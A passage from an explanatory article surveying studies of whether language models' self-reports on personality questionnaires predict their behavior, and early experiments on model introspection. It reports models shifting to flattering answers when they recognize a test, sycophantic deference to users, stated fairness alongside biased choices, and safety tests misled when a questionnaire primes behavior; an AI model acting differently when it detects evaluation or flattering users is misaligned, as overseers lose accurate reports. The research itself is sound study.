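The framework also shows how easily a prompt can change the score. The team wrote prompts describing each trait at nine levels, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "very". In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the scores closely followed the requested levels. Between the lowest and highest settings, the largest PaLM model's typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while that of a small model from the French company Mistral moved by only 0.78. For most larger models, then, a low narcissism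 score depends on both the model and its prompt, and a user who can't see the system prompt can't tell how much it affected the score.

### When a model recognizes the test

People taking a personality test often lean toward the answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for it in models by changing how many items of a 100-item inventory a model saw at once. Each batch went into a new session. A single statement gives little hint of a personality test, while twenty in a row make it obvious. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

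| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downward) |

Every change is in the direction people prefer. A change of 1.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to above roughly 88% of it.

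When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one. All the models in the study had the bias, and it tended to be larger in newer and bigger models. Llama 2's scores shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

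A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content explains part of the shift. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item so that agreeing indicated the opposite of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The answers stayed consistent, with alphas above 0.8 for each trait, so the test was reliable by the usual standard even though its results depended heavily on how many questions were on the page.

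*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extended the method to anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models each answered four questionnaires, and in 14 of the 16 combinations the answers became healthier when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But its answers indicated more drinking when it saw the full questionnaire, so no single correction would work for every test.

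O'Malley had asked the models to answer as a random member of the public, so any flattering answers described an imaginary stranger and not the models themselves. He also points out that his design can't show whether the scores shifted because the models recognized a test. A longer prompt may instead call up a more clinical style of answer, or a model that sees one item with no context may settle on the middle of the scale. If so, the answers to single items are not the unbiased baseline they appear to be. GPT-4's scores in the first column of the table above are mostly near 3, which fits this suspicion. The shift is well established, but there is little reason to treat the scores from either condition as the model's true scores.

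### Making flattery harder

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on job applicants, who also have reason to flatter themselves. They had nine models play 50 invented people whose Big Five profiles the team had set in advance. Each model took the test once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The measure of distortion for a trait is

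$$d=\frac{\text{mean of }(\text{score when faking}-\text{score when honest})}{\text{standard deviation of the same differences}}$$

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, where the lower score is the flattering one.

The distortion was consistently large on the ordinary agreement scale. The team then rearranged the same 60 statements into 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair described the respondent better. The statements in a pair belonged to different traits but were almost equally flattering, so respondents could not make themselves look better by choosing one over the other. An invented example would pair "I am always prepared" with "I make people feel at ease". Counting the choices would give every respondent the same total, so Okada and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a separate level for each trait. The distortion fell substantially, and the scores still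 largely matched the profiles that the team had assigned, though the balance between reducing distortion and matching the profiles varied between language models.

Forced choices therefore make questionnaires more useful. However, the experiment measures how far a score can move when a model is told to fake its answers, not how much a model makes itself look good without being asked. The known profiles used to check the answers also belonged to invented people, and the assistant itself has no known profile to check against.

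Smaller choices by the tester matter too. Salecha and colleagues found that neither reordering the items nor paraphrasing them changed the bias much. But bias is a difference between two conditions, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. Okada and colleagues cite several studies in which minor changes to the prompt or format substantially altered models' answers, and one that found some stability under extensive repetition. Martorell and Bianchi cite other work that found that answers depend on the order and labels of the options and on the earlier conversation. *The Personality Trap* (2026) lists several teams that consider personality tests for models reliable and valid, and three that argue against using self-report tests at all. They disagree partly because a score can be stable under one kind of change but not another.

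### Ratings checked against internal activity

A model's questionnaire score can usually be compared only with more text. Martorell and Bianchi could also compare ratings with their probes of four internal states, and they tracked both through whole conversations. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked for a rating, then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect the next turn.

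Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe readings for all three fell. The ratings also did not reliably distinguish one state from another. Even with probe readings taken right after the question, a rating was linked more closely to its own probe than to any other in only nine of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's happiness rating could therefore reflect its interest more than its happiness. The four ratings also tended to rise and fall together, while the four probe readings did not, as if the models tended to rate everything high or everything low.

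Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate the user. The user ratings tracked the models' self-ratings almost as closely as ratings of "the assistant" did. Much of a self-rating may therefore reflect the mood of the conversation rather than anything particular to the model.

Larger models were somewhat better at separating themselves from the user, but their ratings were no better at matching the specific state in question. All the models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. The probes may also pick up the emotion the text expresses rather than an underlying state. But a rating that doesn't follow even the tone of the model's previous reply is a poor measure of how the model is doing. A trait score adds up dozens of such ratings, which does not remove an error they all share.

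### Tests written for language models

Some researchers now write new questionnaires instead of adapting human ones. The best known is TRAIT, by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Okada and colleagues cite as a validated multiple-choice test. Lee and colleagues developed its approximately 8,000 questions from short human questionnaires on the Big Five and on dark traits including narcissism. In each question, the model chooses among several responses to a concrete situation instead of rating its agreement with a general statement.

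The items of popular personality inventories are all over the web, often with scoring keys, so a model may have learned the expected answers along with the questions. New questions avoid this problem, at least until they too end up in training text. With roughly a thousand questions per trait, an oddly worded item hardly affects the score. Having the model choose between responses also reduces the effect of any tendency to agree with everything.

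Asking a model to choose a response to a situation doesn't solve the main problem. Salecha and colleagues found about the same bias after paraphrasing the questionnaire items, so memory of the exact wording can't be the main cause. A model that can recognize a flattering statement can probably recognize a flattering response to a situation. Its answer on a multiple-choice test is also still only a statement of what it would do. If the test describes a colleague pointing out a mistake, any modern chatbot can pick the option of checking the work and admitting the error. Beitman's chatbot would very likely have picked it too, despite how it treated his corrections.

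## Studies that compare what models say with what they do

A questionnaire score is useful as a forecast only if the model later acts accordingly. To find out, researchers have to measure the behavior separately and compare it with the score. Psychologists call the degree to which a score foretells such behavior its predictive validity, and they usually express it as a correlation. If *x*ᵢ is the self-report in case *i* and *y*ᵢ is the behavior, the correlation is

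$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It is 1 if the behavior rises exactly in step with the self-report, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in behavior that the self-report accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter.

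A "case" can be a model or one model under a particular setting. Researchers can compare models to see whether self-reports differ between those that flatter and those that speak plainly, or compare settings to see whether one model's behavior changes when its description of itself does. The two comparisons can give different answers.

### Broad traits and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all had been through post-training. Each answered 27 times, under different system prompts and randomness settings.

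The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, the researchers had a model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards behind some and penalties behind others. To measure sycophancy, they gave it a moral dilemma with no agreed answer, then repeated the dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and counted how often it changed its answer. A word-association task measured social bias. To measure honesty, they had the model answer factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and state its confidence twice. They checked how well its confidence matched its accuracy and how steady its confidence was.

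Research on people has found, for example, that self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks and agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. That is more than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so some scores were probably related to behavior. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%, so a high score was nearly as likely to go with less of the expected behavior as with more of it. This makes the scores useless for predicting behavior.

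The largest models did somewhat better. For Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, 82% of the associations, including those that weren't statistically significant, ran in the same direction as in humans. It was the only model clearly above chance. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) could have been luck.

Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, then tested how well the models' questionnaire answers and behavior predicted whether they had received this instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received it by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03), which is practically no effect. One of the three wordings of the instruction did produce a statistically significant link with sycophancy, but it was far weaker than the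 link with the questionnaire answers. Telling models to be self-controlled similarly changed their questionnaire answers but not their play in the card game. Since an assigned personality does show in a model's social media posts, a prompt may change a model's tone more easily than its decisions.

One weakness of the study is that it looked for associations within each model, where the only differences came from the system prompt, the randomness setting and chance. Post-training had made most of the self-reports fairly steady, so there was little variation to correlate with behavior. A card game is also very different from what most people do with a chatbot.

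### Behavior closer to everyday use

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real requests that people had made to chatbots, an advice column or an internet forum. Each request came with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

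The trait scores do not depend on replies that the models wrote. For each ready-made reply, the team calculated how probable it was as the model's own answer. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies to a request that show the trait, then averaged the results over all requests that have such a reply:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\log p_{ij}\right)$$

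Here *n* is the number of those requests, *k*ᵢ is the number of replies to request *i* that show the trait, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of the *j*th such reply. A model that tends toward agreeable replies scores high on agreeableness without having to describe itself.

Song and colleagues ranked the Big Five traits in this way for eight open models, and did the same for ten values such as benevolence and power. They then compared the rankings with those from questionnaires:

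| Comparison | Average rank correlation, values | Average rank correlation, Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaire results agree with each other far better than with the models' replies. Results for single models need caution, because a ranking of five traits can change a lot when two of them swap places. For example, Qwen3 235B's replies had a correlation of 0.90 with its answers to the long Big Five questionnaire and 0.05 with its answers to the short one.

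The mismatch is hard to explain by a difference between what the replies and the questionnaires measure alone. Song and colleagues checked this with the human data and found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even for people whose answers weren't used to label the replies.

The wording of the questionnaires seems to explain much of this. An item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness. The team asked models whether an item measured a given trait. The models did well on the 44-item Big Five questionnaire (an average of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and very badly on the realistic replies (0.09). The team then reworded the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewording, the trait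 an item belonged to explained 24% of the variation in scores on this questionnaire, down from 49%, and agreement with the reply probabilities improved a little. So at least part of a model's apparently consistent personality comes from recognizing which questions belong together.

Telling a model to answer as, say, an old person or a conservative changed its questionnaire answers in roughly the way those groups differ in a large European survey. The same instruction also changed the probabilities of its replies, but not in a way that matched the survey, so the model seemed to imitate these groups well only on the questionnaire.

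Reply probabilities are still not quite behavior, because the model might never have written any of the five replies on its own. Longer replies also tend to be less probable whatever they contain, but the gap remained when Song and colleagues corrected for length.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had models write their own replies. They used situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and record what the respondent would do or advise. They built them as follows:

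1. They collected 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.
2. They turned each statement into a piece of advice. A statement about trying to see things from the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people should do so. They dropped statements that can't be advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155.
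3. A language model, Gemini 3, wrote 16 short requests for advice for each statement. Each request presented a choice between two actions, one that fit the statement and one that went against it.
4. Three people checked every scenario, and the team kept the 2,262 that all three approved.
5. Ten people per scenario, from a pool of 550, chose the action they preferred.
6. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times. It had to recommend one action in no more than two sentences, and another model matched the reply to one of the two actions.

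In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone on the human panel preferred waiting, but Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking.

For the self-report, the models rated their agreement with the same pieces of advice from 1 to 7. All 25 models scored below 4 on impulsiveness, but in scenarios where people were divided, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

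That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive advice. The percentage also depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive action, which people chose about 42% of the time over the full set. The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on matching the two scales. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested, within each model, whether its advice followed the statements it had endorsed most strongly. The relation was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

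The team also compared the models' advice with the human answers. Where at least 80% of people preferred the same action, even some of the leading models recommended the other one in 15–20% of cases. Where people were evenly split, a model usually gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, and ten models from different product lines agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so someone who asks a second chatbot will often get the same advice.

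This study measured the advice models gave to users, which may differ from how the models themselves act. A model could urge someone to book the trip and still be careful about its own claims. The team also had to forbid answers that recommended both actions, because otherwise most models hedged.

### Questions about what chatbots actually do

The traits in these studies come from human psychology, so models' self-descriptions may be inaccurate only because the vocabulary doesn't suit them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 new items about known chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation. Factor analysis, a method that groups items whose answers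 rise and fall together, produced five factors. The questionnaire scores were highly reliable by the usual measures.

For the behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five factors. Three model judges, which are language models used to score other models' output, rated all 2,500. The correlations across the 25 models were:

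| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages with the request | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the task and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
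| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Models' self-reports did not predict human ratings on four of the five factors, and the average correlation was only 0.09. The human ratings were noisy, but a perfect self-report should still have reached a correlation of at least 0.55. The failure on guardedness is the most informative because people and model judges agreed most on that factor. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but human raters found it far more guarded.

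Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is moderate, but with only 25 models the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40. The self-report also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), though it was a better predictor of whether a model added offers of further help (0.35).

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges might have called the questionnaire valid. One possible reason for the gap is that the judges and the models they rated had learned similar ideas of a good assistant, and both the questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings partly reflected those ideas. Correcting for length, formatting and enthusiasm did not remove the link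 between the self-reports and the judges' ratings. But the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance, in one test among several, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

The danger is smaller when the judge has a simpler job. Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge only had to identify which of two actions a reply recommended, and it made no mistakes in the 100 cases they checked by hand.

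New vocabulary does not make what models say match what they do. The question format may still be part of the problem, because Contreras's rating-scale items and multiple-choice scenarios produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when both covered the same tendencies. The 20 requests may also have given some tendencies little chance to appear.

### Denied prejudice and biased choices

Developers have obvious reasons to train models against social bias, so models have had plenty of practice at denying it. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with tests on which GPT-4 looked fair. When a question about a member of some group couldn't be answered from the information given, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements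 such as "women are bad at managing people".

Bai and colleagues then adapted a test that psychologists use on people who say they aren't prejudiced. The human version measures how quickly someone pairs words with groups, while the version for models records which pairs they choose. A post on a statistics blog, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), gives the wording of one prompt, in which the model has to write either Julia or Ben after each word in a list that includes "home", "wedding" and "management". In an example with "white" and "black", GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

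The study tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them. A biased association is not necessarily a biased act, however. A model that writes "Julia" after "wedding" may only be repeating a pattern from its training text because the task gives it little other information.

Bai and colleagues therefore also gave the models decisions to make. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to suggest Julia for the wedding workshop. In another, it was more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and applicants with typically white names for higher-status ones. Across the models, the decisions were biased for 19 of the 21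 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations.

These models are old, and later ones may do better or worse. The models also had to compare two people, which brings out small preferences that might not show if they assessed each person separately. Still, the study gives a clear example of a trait that is absent from models' answers when a prompt names it but present in their decisions when the trait isn't mentioned.

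### Asking about a single act

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) reconsider what their result in *The Personality Illusion* meant. They point out that broad traits are poor predictors of specific acts even in people, where the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20. Knowing that someone is agreeable, for example, doesn't tell you much about whether she will give in on a particular question. If a study fails to find such a weak relation in a model, the questionnaire may be at fault.

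They therefore turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that predicts an act from what a person says about that act. A person's intention depends on whether they think the act is a good idea (attitude), what they think others expect (subjective norm) and whether they feel able to do it (perceived control). The intention then leads to the act. The questions have to specify the action, its target, the context and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47, which accounts for roughly 22% of the variation, compared with at most about 4% for most broad traits.

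A Big Five item describes the respondent as "someone who is cautious". The corresponding item in the new questionnaire describes intending to turn over cards carefully when making risky decisions in this game. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such items for risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and social bias, in two versions that described opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version described keeping to an independent judgment and the other described deferring to others when uncertain. They tested 11 models, most of them different from those in the earlier study.

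When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the new items predicted behavior. The average correlation, leaving out social bias, was 0.40, within the range for people. The Big Five still didn't predict behavior under the same conditions. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave statistically significant results, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Specific questions therefore helped a great deal, and the broad questions were part of the problem in the earlier study.

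Models varied widely around this average. Across all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of −0.53, so Sonnet's behavior tended to go against its stated attitudes and intentions.

### The questionnaire as part of the prompt

A forecast usually has to hold in a conversation that hasn't started yet, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another. The correlations between self-report and behavior changed as follows:

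| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Correlation of the behavior between the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the prediction disappears completely. The models described themselves similarly in both arrangements, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other (last column). For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between the two was −0.96, so the settings where it gave in most with the questionnaire in view were those where it gave in least without it.

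When the questionnaire and the behavioral test share a conversation, the model's input during the test includes the questionnaire and its own answers. A questionnaire about independent judgment can then act as a mild instruction to judge independently, or the model may simply agree with whichever policy it has just read about. In both cases, the self-report and the behavior match because the same text influenced both, so the match is weak evidence of how the model acts without that text. People also like to be consistent with what they have just said, but they still remember the questionnaire when they move to a new setting, whereas a model normally starts a new conversation without it.

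Kocielnik and colleagues point out that, in safety testing, a model might seem to have its sycophancy under control because the tester asked about it first. Users have no reason to begin by asking, so they would see different behavior.

The honesty result mostly held after the separation. How a model handles its confidence seems to depend less on the immediate conversation, so a self-report can be informative about that behavior in other conversations. A correlation of 0.53 means that the self-reports account for about 28% of the variation in the behavior. However, a small group of models accounted for much of this result, and the team calls it provisional because they could not run one of their usual checks on the honesty questionnaire.

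The negative correlation for social bias is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try so hard to suppress a bias that it comes out more strongly. It could also result from the scoring method. The team reversed the sign of the behavioral score depending on which policy the questionnaire described, so a model that always endorses fairness and always gives the same stereotyped associations could produce a negative correlation without trying to suppress a bias. The near-perfect consistency of the associations (0.98) fits this explanation. Under either explanation, a stated intention to be unbiased did not indicate unbiased associations, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in older models.

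To give the models a more definite identity, the team assigned them 30 different characters, each with its own description. This generally made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next. But only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had given self-reports that predicted their behavior in separate conversations before the characters were assigned, and their correlations were lower afterward. No other model's self-reports became predictive.

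### Which self-reports predict behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports might still help someone choose between models, because in their data the models that described themselves differently also behaved differently. The comparisons of 25 models by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which cover more than twice as many models, give little support to this. In both, self-descriptions mostly failed to rank the models correctly. The questions were about fairly general tendencies, so narrower ones might rank models better if tested on a large enough sample.

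A model's self-report is currently most trustworthy when the question is about one well-defined behavior that changes little with the conversation, and the model's earlier answers have proved accurate. A model's attitude toward adjusting its confidence comes closest to meeting these conditions, and its tendency to add unrequested offers may be another example. Within the same conversation, a stated intention can predict sycophancy fairly well, but only while the question stays in the input. Scores on broad traits have been the least reliable guide to behavior, whether the traits come from human psychology or from the behavior of chatbots.

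"Are you narcissistic?" is about a broad trait rather than a particular act, and the flattering answer is obvious. None of these studies tested narcissism, but they give little reason to think the answer would predict the chatbot's behavior well. Beitman could have asked a narrower question, such as whether the chatbot would keep defending a reference after he had shown it to be false. The answer would have been a prediction he could test. But asking might have made the chatbot more careful with references for the rest of that chat, so he would have had to test the prediction in a new one.

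## Experiments on whether a model can observe itself

A model that describes its behavior badly on a questionnaire might still have some access to its own workings that its answers did not use. Introspection is, roughly, reporting an internal state based on the state itself rather than on outside evidence about it. If models can introspect, at least some of their statements about themselves are based on more than training text. Researchers disagree about how to define introspection more precisely, and a small experiment on a technical setting illustrates the disagreement.

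### The temperature experiment

The program that draws each token has a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If the model gives the token *w* a probability of *P*(*w*), then at temperature *T* the program uses the adjusted probability

$$P_T(w)=\frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the choice is between "No" at 60% and "Yes" at 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures alone, 0.5 raises "No" to 69%, and 2 lowers it to 55%. Text written at a high temperature is more varied and sometimes ungrammatical. The user or operator sets the number outside the network, so the model can't look it up. People have no such setting, so the model can't simply imitate human self-descriptions either.

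Comșa and Shanahan dismissed Gemini's account of how it wrote its elephant poem as imitation, but they thought a report on temperature could be different. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had none. When they told it that it had one, it judged a low setting correctly but got a high one wrong. It answered correctly when they had it write a short sentence about elephants first and then judge the temperature from that sentence. They define a report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links the internal state to the report. They count this as a minimal case because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

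Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose a man wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while he slept. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, and the fever helped cause his answer, but he has only read a thermometer. They therefore require privileged access, the ability to know one's own state better than an observer with the same outside evidence. On their definition, a model's way of learning its own state must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that guesses its sampling temperature by rereading a sentence it wrote would fail even if it were always right, because anyone can read the sentence.

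Their experiments suggest that the guess is also often wrong. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and varied the real temperature from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature of its own sentences and those of the other models. No model beat chance, and none judged its own temperature better than the other models did. These four models' reports are inaccurate, so they also fail Comșa and Shanahan's test. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so the first result has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

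A third definition comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which sets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, which is also Šekrst's condition for counting a report as testimony.
3. Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through text that the model has already written.
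4. Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it.

The temperature guess fails the third. The fourth excludes, for example, a case where an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to answer the question, and then says "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is correct, but the model did not recognize its state until it produced the word.

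The stricter definitions of self-observation are the useful ones for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is narcissistic. If a chatbot can only reread the conversation and draw conclusions from it, the user could do the same without asking it.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test of privileged access that others have since copied. It works like this:

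1. Record how model A responds to many prompts.
2. Train A to predict some property of its responses from the prompt alone. An invented example would be whether its reply recommends the cheaper of two products.
3. Train a second model, B, on the same records of A's behavior.
4. Have both predict A's responses to new prompts.

If A predicts its own replies better than B does, it probably used information about itself that the records don't contain. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage. It may arise because A can begin to work out internally what it would say, while B can only extrapolate from the records. That would still count as privileged access, but only to one reply at a time.

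The advantage doesn't appear everywhere. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each on claims about its own behavior and on claims about the other's. Training improved the predictions considerably, but a model trained on the other's record predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model itself did, so the record apparently contained everything useful for the prediction. This result weakens any general claim based on Binder and colleagues' work, though larger models may still have an advantage.

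Another design requires no special training. A language model's probabilities reflect a kind of knowledge of grammar, since it should assign a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" than to "The keys is on the table". Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked models for grammar judgments and compared these with the probabilities. If a model's judgments draw on its own knowledge, they should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. They did to some extent, but according to Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, similarity between models largely explained this. A model's judgments also fit the probabilities of closely related models well, and because a model is most similar to itself, similarity alone would give its own probabilities some advantage.

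*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Some of the evidence for such access comes from training language models to describe a network's internal activity. This usually works better when the model being trained starts as a copy of that network than when it starts as a different model.

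### Tendencies learned from examples

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether models can describe their own traits than experiments that ask them to predict a single reply. The researchers trained models on examples that showed a new tendency without naming it, such as always choosing a gamble over a sure payment, with no mention of risk. They then asked the models about their attitude to risk in a new conversation. A correct answer couldn't come from a description in the training examples, because there was none. The models could sometimes describe what they had learned.

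Atkinson and colleagues have since examined how such reports arise, using a more exact version of the task that Plunkett and colleagues had introduced in 2025. They trained open models to choose products on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five randomly generated preference weights, *p*₁ to *p*₅, for attributes such as noise and price. The correct choice was the product with the higher value of

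$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\frac{x_i-a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max}-a_i^{\min}}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the product's value on attribute *i* and the *a*'s are the lowest and highest values that this attribute can take. The model saw pairs of products and the correct choices, but never the weights. Atkinson and colleagues then asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, common sense was no help.

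Early in training, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in training, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly, to 0.92, while the correlation for its reports had jumped to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. None of the smaller Qwen3 models learned to report as accurately. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights implied by their choices, so they tended to report higher weights where the implied weights were lower.

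The change seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. A network processes text through a stack of layers, and in the later, accurate version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter version, which normally failed to report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can only use preferences stored early enough.

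They also looked for a sign of honest reporting that they could check without reading the reports. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate model, they measured how far the same learned components contributed to both choosing and reporting. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. But the two groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is false.

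These results support Betley and colleagues' finding and give it a plausible mechanism. They also show that a model can act on a tendency through much of training before it can describe that tendency. However, the preferences were simple. They also belonged to invented characters such as Gregor Samsa, so the model may have learned more about the characters than about itself. That difference may be smaller than it seems if the assistant is itself a character that the network plays.

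### Concepts injected into the network

The experiments so far compare reports with behavior. Lindsey instead changed the internal state directly and looked at whether the report changed with it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the network's activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity, just before it answers the request "Tell me about" a certain word.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for the word's concept.
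3. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.
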